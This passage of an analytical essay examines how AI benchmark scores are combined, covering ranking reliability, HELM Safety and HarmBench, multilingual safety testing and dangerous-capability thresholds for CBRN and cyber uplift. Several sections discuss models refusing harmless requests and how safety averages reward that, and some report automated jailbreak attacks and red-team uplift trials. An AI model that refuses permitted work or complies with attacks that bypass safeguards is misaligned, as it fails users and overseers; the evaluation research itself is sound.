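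The remedy therefore differs too. The evaluator has to decide how much of the score should come from science and how much from art and sports, but doesn't need to repair items or look for anchors. BenchHub compared sets of 1,000 items drawn in four ways: at random, in balanced proportions by subject, and in the proportions of two existing evaluations. A model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 points across the four, enough to reorder close competitors. Among pairs of models with overall scores within five points of each other, the typical gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points in an average subject category.

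The mix of items in a test set can affect which model a buyer picks. On the balanced set, Qwen3-Next-80B came first, ahead of the smaller Qwen3-30B. On a set built for a legal chatbot from items on law, reasoning and free-form writing, the smaller model came first. This gives a law firm good reason to choose the smaller model, but it doesn't show that the balanced ranking is wrong.

### How large a gap is safe

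Many small gaps are unreliable even before anyone asks about DIF. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many items a benchmark needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level:

N = (2.8 × s / d)²,

where d is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the two models. For A and B, d is 0.004 and s is about 0.45, so N is about 98,000. A benchmark of 1,000 items is nowhere near long enough to rank them.

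By this standard, MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items were too few for four of the nine neighboring pairs in its top ten. The number rose to six after accounting for the tendency of items on the same subject to favor the same model. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found a similar pattern for 15 models on MMLU in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. The models were clearly ordered when the analysis counted every answer as separate evidence, but when it treated the 57 subjects as a sample of those MMLU might have covered, the ranks overlapped and three models could each have ranked fourth.

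Adding more items of the same kind reduces sampling noise, but not the effect of differential item functioning (DIF). If models A and B disagreed on a fifth of MMLU's 14,042 items, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a one-point lead would be statistically significant. That lead could still come entirely from items that favor A's model family, and a benchmark twice as long would have twice as many of those items.

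Zheng and Yang's results give some idea of how quickly this risk shrinks as the gap grows. They report how often the ranking reverses among all pairs within one, two, three and five points of each other. If the pairs are spread evenly over that range, the reversal rates for the separate bands are roughly as follows.

| Gap on the full benchmark | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
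| Up to 1 point | 47% | 42% | 41% | 31% |
| 1 to 2 points | 33% | 26% | 23% | 7% |
| 2 to 3 points | 19% | 13% | 9% | about 0% |
| 3 to 5 points | 9% | 5% | 2% | about 0% |

These rates come from the estimator that gave the larger effects, so they may be too high. Even so, a two-point lead on MMLU-Pro isn't secure, while a five-point lead nearly always holds on the four benchmarks. The models all predate RouterEval's release in March 2025. They include none of today's leading models, and there are too few of those to repeat the analysis.

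For recent models, the only tests are of whether score gaps exceed sampling noise, and the gap needed for significance depends on the benchmark. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which has 413 questions, only two of the 12 pairs of neighboring models were statistically distinguishable, with gaps of 7.3 and 5.3 points. The other ten gaps were below 3 points. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), 34 of 36 gaps between models were significant, and the two exceptions were gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points between neighboring models.

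Defenders of a single score can therefore claim that a lead of several points usually survives a different choice of items from the same benchmark. Critics can claim that a first-place lead of less than a point, or of two or three points on some benchmarks, depends on which items the benchmark includes. Neither side can use the low-DIF ranking to show which model is better.

Even a large lead on a benchmark holds only for the kind of work the benchmark samples. On the 100 programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, which could be chance, and Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points, which is too much to be chance. GPT-6 Astra therefore led Fable 5.1 by about 17 points on these tasks, which test software engineering in unfamiliar code. But on Epoch AI's software engineering index, Lee puts Fable 5.1 three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

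## What safety scores for refusal and truthfulness combine

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard rates how safely each language model behaves by averaging its scores on five benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose the benchmarks to cover different risks (*HELM Safety*, 2024).

| Benchmark | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| BBQ | answer questions about people without relying on stereotypes |
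| SimpleSafetyTests | refuse 100 short, plainly harmful requests |
| Anthropic Red Team | stay harmless in conversations where people tried to provoke it |
| HarmBench | refuse harmful requests of several kinds |
| XSTest | refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look similar |

BBQ is multiple choice. For the other four benchmarks, two language models judge each response. The leaderboard puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and each benchmark counts for a fifth of the overall score.

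Although the benchmarks are weighted equally, some affect the ranking less than others because nearly every model now passes nearly every item on them. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. Suppose scores across models have a standard deviation of 0.20 on HarmBench and 0.02 on each of the other three, and the four are uncorrelated. HarmBench would then account for about 97% of the variance in their average. The three benchmarks with high pass rates still make every model look safer by raising its overall score. A model that refused only half of HarmBench's requests and scored 0.93 on the other four benchmarks would get 0.84 overall.

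Small differences between high scores can still matter. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team. A model that scores 0.957 fails 43 of 1,000 prompts and one that scores 0.999 fails one, but this difference changes an average of five benchmarks by less than a percentage point. Their IRT model spreads the 67 models over almost five units of ability. The upper end of that range depends on a handful of failures, so a few mistakes by a judge could change it substantially.

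The HarmBench score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get a harmful answer. When Kaiyom and colleagues used prompts altered by an automated attack, nine models' scores fell by 26% on average, and some models changed rank. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary prompts (0.90 to 0.85) but lower on the altered ones (0.60 to 0.77).

Kaiyom and colleagues warned from the start that HELM Safety can't certify a model as safe, and that the top models' high scores suggested saturation. HELM, the software behind the leaderboard, entered maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Harder replacements for the saturated benchmarks therefore seem unlikely.

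### Whether HarmBench measures one tendency

HarmBench accounts for most of the separation between models. It may measure a general tendency to decline harmful requests, which Stewart and colleagues call harmful refusal. They tested whether this one tendency could explain the HarmBench answers of 81 models, using results they took from the leaderboard in June 2026. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, and they kept 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests (set in a longer scenario) and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

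They fitted several IRT models to 80% of the answers, used each to predict the other 20%, and repeated this for five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the IRT model assigned to the actual outcome. Always predicting 50% gives a log-loss of 0.693. The last column converts each log-loss into a typical probability.

| Abilities in the IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
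|---|---|---|
| One, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, one-parameter | 0.330 | 72% |
| One, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten, without labels | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one for each harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

Models with several abilities predict better than a model with one. The three-ability model has fewer parameters than the seven-ability model and predicts almost as well, so Stewart and colleagues prefer it, though they don't claim that three is the true number of abilities.

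In the first row, the program seems to have failed to find the best solution. The one-parameter formula is a special case of the two-parameter one, so the two-parameter formula should fit the answers used for fitting at least as well, but it fitted them much worse. The fair comparison is therefore with 0.322 or 0.330, not 0.470. Three abilities also gave a lower log-loss than one under the one-parameter formula (0.263 compared with 0.330), so their advantage doesn't depend on the failed fit.

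Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. Models' abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but their ability on copyright items correlated at only 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues argue convincingly that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, so a model can pass because it hasn't memorized the text. If a developer raised a model's pass rate on copyright items from 40% to 80%, its HarmBench score would rise by ten percentage points even if it refused no additional requests for help with crimes or weapons.

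Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and compared a one-ability model with a model that had separate abilities for direct and contextual requests. The second ability lowered log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, and log-loss fell in all five splits. This gain of 0.015 is about a quarter of the 0.064 gain in the main analysis. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the items differed and the one-ability baseline was the three-parameter model in the main analysis but the two-parameter model in the follow-up. If the two-parameter fit had some trouble here as well, even 0.015 may overstate the gain.

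Direct and contextual refusal therefore appear closely related but not identical. The five splits reuse the same 81 models, the newest from November 2025, so they don't show that the same structure holds for today's leading models.

### Thirteen flagged items or one

Stewart and colleagues first used the Mantel-Haenszel test to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on a single HarmBench ability, and flagged 13 items. The two groups had similar average pass rates, 0.866 and 0.889. The researchers then repeated the test with narrower abilities and used logistic regression as a check.

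| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One HarmBench ability | 13 | 17 |
| Ability on direct, contextual or copyright items, as appropriate | 1 | 2 |
| Ability in the item's own harm domain | 2 | 5 |

The drop from 13 flags to 1 may mean that the single score created the flags, as matching models A and B on their 70% totals would. Suppose a test has 200 direct requests and 100 copyright items. Developer P's models pass 90% of the direct requests and 60% of the copyright items, while developer Q's models pass 80% of each. Both average 80% overall, so after matching on the total, the direct requests seem to favor P and the copyright items seem to favor Q. Matching separately on each kind of request would remove these flags.

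Alternatively, the narrower matching may have absorbed real differences between the developers. In the example, P's models refuse direct requests more often. Once the analyst estimates a separate ability from those requests, this difference becomes impact, which a DIF test is designed to ignore. The analyst also estimates the narrower abilities from the same items that the test examines. If a developer had trained its models on most of HarmBench's direct requests, the models would get a high ability estimate for direct requests, and the test would flag few of those items.

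Both readings fit the results, and in the example both are correct. Items can be flagged without being faulty, and the flags can disappear even when the two developers' models behave differently. A buyer would learn more from each developer's pass rate on each of the three kinds of request than from either count, but Stewart and colleagues report only the overall averages.

Their less strict results suggest that some differences remain. With a separate 5% cut-off for each item, chance alone should flag about 20 of the 398 items. Matching on one ability flagged 94, and matching by kind of request still flagged 50. Only seven of those 50 were copyright items, close to the five expected by chance. The excess is mostly in direct and contextual requests, although the small groups of related models may have inflated it. When the researchers matched by harm domain, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged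 two items, both in cybercrime, and logistic regression flagged five, four of them in cybercrime.

Some of the matched models in the single-score comparison may also not have been equally able even on one scale, if their ability estimates came from the two-parameter fit that went wrong. A poor fit can still rank models correctly, so this may not have mattered much, but repeating the comparison with the one-parameter model would be an easy way to check.

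### Eight benchmarks and three factors

HarmBench contains only requests that a model should refuse. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied a wider set of behaviors. They collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the usual limit of 0.08.

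| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks grade answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | a search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. A model's record of refusing harmful requests is therefore a very poor predictor of its score on the truthfulness factor, and an average of the two doesn't show how the model did on either.

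The names of the factors are less certain than the finding that one factor isn't enough. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The three groups also match the three styles of grading in the last column. A model that phrases its refusals unusually might fail both benchmarks that search for set phrases, which would make their scores correlate regardless of what they were meant to measure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of patterns, and the only finding they consider robust is that at least two abilities are needed. They don't test whether differences in grading explain the grouping, which they could do by regrading all the answers with one judge.

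Grading also makes the truthfulness results noisy. When the researchers collected answers from the same model services more than once, the grades changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items.

An analysis of individual items supports using more than one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted the answers of models left out of the fitting, which is harder than predicting missing answers from models included in it. Their figures imply that the typical probability given to the actual answer rose from 66% with one ability to 67% with two and 68% with three. These gains are small for any single answer but far too consistent across almost 680,000 answers to be due to chance.

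### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

The clearest conflict is within the refusal factor. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with them at −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, presumably because many models react to alarming words or topics.

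This behavior can raise an average score. The suite has five benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The next table uses that mix to score two imaginary models and a program that refuses everything.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average of the six benchmarks | Both behaviors weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 96% | 70% | 92% | 83% |
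| Selective model | 88% | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Program that refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 83% | 50% |

The strict model leads on the plain average only because so many of the suite's benchmarks consist of harmful requests. The program that refuses everything scores 83%. HELM Safety has a similar imbalance, since only one of its five benchmarks, XSTest, is designed to test for needless refusals.

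Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a composite of conflicting benchmarks is also hard to estimate from a short test. They averaged scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and tried to reproduce the models' ranking from 25 items, using each answer to choose the next item. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing a harmless request counted as a pass, the correlation rose to 0.96.

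They regard the reversed composite as more coherent, which is true if the aim is to measure strictness. As a safety score, it would wrongly reward models for refusing harmless requests. An evaluator who values both behaviors has good reason to combine the scores even if they tend to move in opposite directions, but should expect to need more items and should also publish the two scores separately.

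### How stable the item estimates are

Short tests like these rely on items with high discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked whether such items also have high discrimination in a different set of models. They randomly divided the models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured the discrimination of those items in the other. They repeated this ten times.

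| | Discrimination kept, without a prior | Discrimination kept, with a prior |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without a prior, an AdvBench item with an estimated discrimination of 5 in one half would typically have an estimate of about 1.4 in the other. If an item perfectly separates the weaker and stronger models, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. The highest estimates are therefore often the ones that chance raised the most. A prior on discrimination limits these extreme estimates, which is partly why more of an item's estimate seems to carry over to the other half.

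Related models fell in both halves, as in Paquin and Jain's check on MMLU, so the estimates may be less stable for a new developer's models. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item parameters are specific to the set of models tested. This is another reason to give weight to the one-parameter results in the HarmBench audit, which don't require estimating each item's discrimination.

### Refusal in other languages

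A safety score from English prompts may not hold for people who use other languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes emerging evidence that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training text.

In 2025, government bodies from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested how safely two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, respond in English and nine other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

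On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Other languages were usually slightly behind English, and all were within roughly 10% to 15% of it. The gap depended on the type of harm. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to bypass them, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A single multilingual average would hide this exception.

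The grading could easily have created or hidden gaps of this size. Vij and colleagues also had a language model judge the responses, and it disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The automated judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The human judgments are better evidence, but most languages had few annotators, and each language had its own, so standards may have differed between languages.

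Local law can also change the right answer to an item. The Cantonese annotators judged responses by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired. A prompt about copying the poem tests respect for copyright only where the poem is still protected. This legal difference causes DIF that careful translation would not remove.

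The models in the exercise are now old, and most results come from a single run. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes its purpose as building a better shared way to test models across languages, and it is more useful for that than as a guide to current models.

A larger study found that English isn't always the safest language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages to 61 model configurations, which were 16 models under various settings. They collected ten responses to each prompt and fitted

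P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

Here θ is the model's general safety, δ is the change in its safety in that language, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, α is the prompt's discrimination, and τ is the prompt's DIF in that language. As with the translated mathematics problems, the answers don't show whether the models are weaker in a language or the language is harder, so the split between δ and γ depends on the priors. The split between γ and τ depends on 40 anchor prompts, which the researchers chose using the same answers.

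The raw rates don't have this problem. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, so these are not 22 independent models. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the prompts in other languages, and found this in only 2.2% of cases. On another benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, including eight from OpenAI.

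Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few severe mistranslations caused some of the largest values. Native speakers also found that some perfectly translated prompts had large gaps, and suggested that the concepts in them fitted the local culture poorly.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict both the HarmBench audit and the three-factor study. In their data the leading factor was 7.4 times as large as the next one, though only 3.3 times as large on the other benchmark. But a model should refuse all the prompts they used, so their analysis couldn't reveal a conflict between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones, or a separate ability for truthfulness. They also counted several settings of the same model as separate test-takers, and the unusually high unsafe rates of some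 Grok versions probably made the leading factor larger. The studies suggest that models which refuse one kind of dangerous request usually refuse others, but they don't support extending that single tendency to everything in a safety average.

### When a composite is justified

A composite can be useful even if it measures more than one ability. A government buying a chatbot may care about refusals, needless refusals and false statements, but has to choose one product. A composite can rank the products, but the ranking depends on its makers' judgment of how much each behavior matters, which they should state and defend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also ask for this, and for separate results wherever benchmarks measure different abilities.

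Some benchmarks already do part of this. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that control physical systems, weights its four groups of measures equally by default. It acknowledges that no data support this choice, publishes the four results beside the total, and recommends checking whether the ranking changes under other weights. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on the security of AI-written code, provides one score weighted by severity and importance, another with equal weights, and separate results by scenario and programming language.

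Severity weights make sense for safety because some failures are more harmful than others. If a benchmark has 90 requests for rude jokes and 10 for help with serious crimes, a model that refuses all the joke requests and none of the crime requests scores 90%. Giving each crime request 20 times the weight of a joke request lowers the score to 31%. The factor of 20 still has to be justified, but a plain average is also a choice of weights, and hardly anyone would defend weighting the two equally.

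If one model does better on every component, it ranks higher under any positive weights. When each model does better on a different component, an evaluator can report the weight at which their order changes. The strict model in the earlier table beats the selective one only if refusing harmful requests gets more than 73% of the weight. Refusal got 83% because five of the six benchmarks tested it.

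## Which summary a dangerous-capability decision needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone cause harm, whereas a refusal benchmark measures whether the model declines to help. The developer uses the evaluation's result to decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

### From test scores to a threshold judgment

Most leading developers have published a safety framework that ties decisions about dangerous capabilities to thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ideally, a developer first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses measurable indicators of capability and pairs each with a standard for safeguards.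 If an indicator passes a set level, the safeguards must meet the standard, and if they can't, development or release stops until they do. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Someone therefore has to judge whether a set of scores means a threshold has been crossed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra one level in each of three categories: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry together, and below High for AI self-improvement. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Four tests of laboratory knowledge are relevant to this level, and each has its own threshold, based on expert performance.

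| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI notes that three of the four results are above their lines and treats Astra as High as a precaution, rather than averaging the results. Two of those three tests may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them, which would leave one result above its line and one below.

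Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on ability, since the model might have known the answers it withheld. This choice determines the result on the multiple-choice test, because it adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. Doing the same here would give 86%.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of how well a model predicts experimental results, and Astra did not cross the threshold on any of them. Averaging the four scores would be meaningless because one test reports a correlation, another a share of variance explained, and another an error that falls as performance improves.

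Other developers also reduce many results to a few verdicts. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists results test by test for cybersecurity and for chemistry and biology, then gives the model one overall rating, "moderate". Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its open-weight model "Limited" in each of four risk domains. Both companies compare their model with other open-weight models, so these ratings mean that releasing it would add little to existing risks. Beam's single rating for biological weapons covers very uneven results. Among 13 models, Beam came first on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens and eleventh on two tests of multistep work with software tools.

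*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes similar verdicts at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic treated its Mythos Preview model as above its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons and below its higher one, while Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its only such threshold. Anthropic's policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would cross a threshold. Companies also base their thresholds on different things. In cybersecurity, Google uses the extra harm expected and OpenAI uses what the model can do, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

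### When every stage has to succeed

How to combine several results depends on the route to harm. If an attack has five independent stages and all of them must succeed, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the five stages' success rates.

| | Success rate at each stage | Average | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With model P | 95%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 10% | 74% | 6% |
| With model Q | 74%, 74%, 74%, 74%, 74% | 74% | 22% |

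An attacker with Q is more than three times as likely to succeed, though the averages are equal. The product also shows which improvements to worry about. Raising P's last stage from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance of success, while raising its first stage to 100% increases that chance only from 6.5% to 6.8%.

In practice, stages are rarely independent, because someone skilled enough for one stage is more likely to manage the next. In the extreme case, 74% of attackers with Q succeed at every stage and the rest fail at every stage, so the overall chance of success is 74%. With P, the overall chance can never exceed 10%, the rate at the weakest stage. Anterola and colleagues therefore define each rate for a particular kind of attacker who has already completed the earlier stages. Multiplying these rates gives the exact overall chance, but they are harder to estimate.

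They also point out that a stage may offer several routes, any one of which is enough to pass it. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. If P's last stage had three such routes, the overall chance would rise from 6% to 18%.

Tests that award partial credit can therefore make a model look more capable of a complete attack than it is. Meta had four models try to break into ten practice machines. When a model failed a step, the evaluators supplied the result so that it could try the next one. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average, but none fully compromised any machine.

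### When one domain is enough

Some thresholds are meant to detect strong ability in any single domain, because that is enough for harm. For example, a policy might restrict any model that succeeds at half or more of the tasks in any of five domains. A model with rates of 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 62% would be restricted, although its average is only 14%. The evaluator should therefore use the highest rate rather than worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest.

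OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help or, given a general goal, devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. A poor result on the second condition would not have offset these findings.

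The highest of several scores needs more checking than an average, because chance inflates it. With 20 tasks per domain, a model whose true rate is 40% in all five domains would score above 50% in at least one about half the time. Partial pooling would prevent many of these false alarms, but it could also hide a domain where the true rate really is higher. Retesting the high domain on new tasks is a better check.

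If several routes lead to harms of different sizes, an evaluator can calculate the expected harm from each route by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then add up the results. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks, using inputs they call illustrative. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Around 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, so the total is a poor measure of the risk of a single catastrophe.

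### Uplift in four domains

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured how far uplift differs between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model compared with public tools alone. The 527 participants, who had little or no training in the relevant science, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and nobody carried them out.

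Each domain had three groups. One wrote plans using web search and returned on a second day to revise them with an unreleased model. Another used only web search, and a third had the model from the start. The researchers could therefore measure the model's effect on making a plan and on revising one. At least two technical experts and two experts in the operations of violent groups rated each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model.

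Gupta and colleagues called uplift material if at least one measure improved significantly and by at least 10% of its scale, both in making plans and in revising them. The last two columns of the table give the experts' average estimates of the chance that a plan would succeed as far as delivery, first for plans made with the model and then for plans revised with it.

| Domain | Material uplift | Help rated expert-level or better | Technical experts: made / revised | Operational experts: made / revised |
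|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | 12% / 11% | 17% / 28% |
| Biological | no | 19% | 7% / 7% | 21% / 29% |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 28% / 17% | 21% / 28% |
| Nuclear | no | 26% | 8% / 9% | 14% / 14% |

Expert-level help was much more common than material uplift. Chemistry had the most expert-level help but did not meet the standard for uplift. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for both biology and chemistry. This study casts some doubt on that practice because biology would have been a poor guide to chemistry, though the study tested a different model.

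In at least one domain, the model had significant effects on both making and revising plans, but in opposite directions, so an average would have hidden them. The evidence on revising is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, and four more hours of work might have improved them anyway.

Requiring uplift in both making and revising plans helps prevent false alarms, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. Gupta and colleagues found that the model improved the operational side of chemical plans when people revised them, yet chemistry still counts as having no material uplift. Even for radiological weapons, they describe the improvement mainly in plans made from scratch. A more cautious developer would count either kind of improvement as material uplift.

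The order of the calculations also affects the result. As a separate reliability check, Gupta and colleagues took the lower of the technical and operational estimates, which is sensible if a plan needs both kinds of competence. They averaged the made and revised plans first, which gives 23% for radiological weapons. Taking the lower estimate first gives 21% for made plans and 17% for revised ones. All three figures are above the radiological line of 7%, which comes from the share of known radiological plots that led to an actual release. The chemical line, set in the same way, is 55%, so 23% would be far below it.

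### Why cybersecurity has a usable indicator

Anterola and colleagues looked for one test in each field that all companies could use as a trigger. They wanted a test that leading models had not saturated, that others had validated, and that measured something close to the actual risk. For cybersecurity they chose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, because it shows how often a model completes the whole attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished twice, and Mythos Preview finished six times.

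The lowest trigger set by Anterola and colleagues is any complete attack within a fixed computing budget. They prefer this to a threshold such as 5% because no model had completed an attack before 2026 and any percentage would be open to dispute. To guard against flukes, they require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name, a single success always meets that requirement, so the safeguard has no effect. The chance of setting off the trigger therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would set it off in 40% of tests with ten attempts and 92% of tests with 50. Anterola and colleagues do say that evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance.

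Their data cover models only up to April 2026. Leading models had already passed the lowest trigger by then, and the authors think the open question is about higher levels, such as attacks on hardened targets.

They found no equivalent test for biology. Some knowledge tests are saturated, and most cover only the early stages of an attack. The closest to a test of all the stages is a series of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people, but outsiders can't repeat them. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Biology also lacks the records of real attacks that cybersecurity researchers can use to check their estimates.

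For now, Anterola and colleagues can only describe what a biological trigger might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The trigger would fire if success became, for example, twice as likely in at least a tenth of the simulated cases. They argue that this improvement would have to come from the hardest stages, because more help where models already excel leaves the overall chance of success unchanged.

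The product rule doesn't fully support that argument. If the first stage in the example with model P had a 40% chance of success without AI, raising it to 95% would more than double the overall chance, from 2.7% to 6.5%, although the final stage would still keep it low. A trigger based on the ratio could therefore fire when one based on the absolute chance does not.

### Differences between users

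A model's help also varies with the user and the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomized study of 153 people, access to models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift by level of expertise and measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

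Even people with similar backgrounds can get very different results. Reflection recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biological task, and an expert scored the plans.

| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
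| Participants who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Highest score | 56 | about 4 |

One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1.

The median describes the typical novice, who made no progress with either model, and Kimi's mean mostly reflects one person's score. A decision about misuse depends on what share of users would get far enough to be dangerous, and a group of ten is too small to measure that share if it is low. If one novice in ten could score 56 with Beam, a group of ten would include no such person 35% of the time.

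Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and that its result was not statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because every group used a model, so it can only compare Beam with Kimi. Kimi's one high score is a good reason to run a larger trial.

The same problem arises when one user makes several attempts. On one of the tests of multistep computer work, Beam averaged 28% and ranked eleventh of 13 models. When only the best of three attempts at each task counted, it scored 52% and ranked fifth. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can tell which attempt is best.

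### How scoring choices change cybersecurity results

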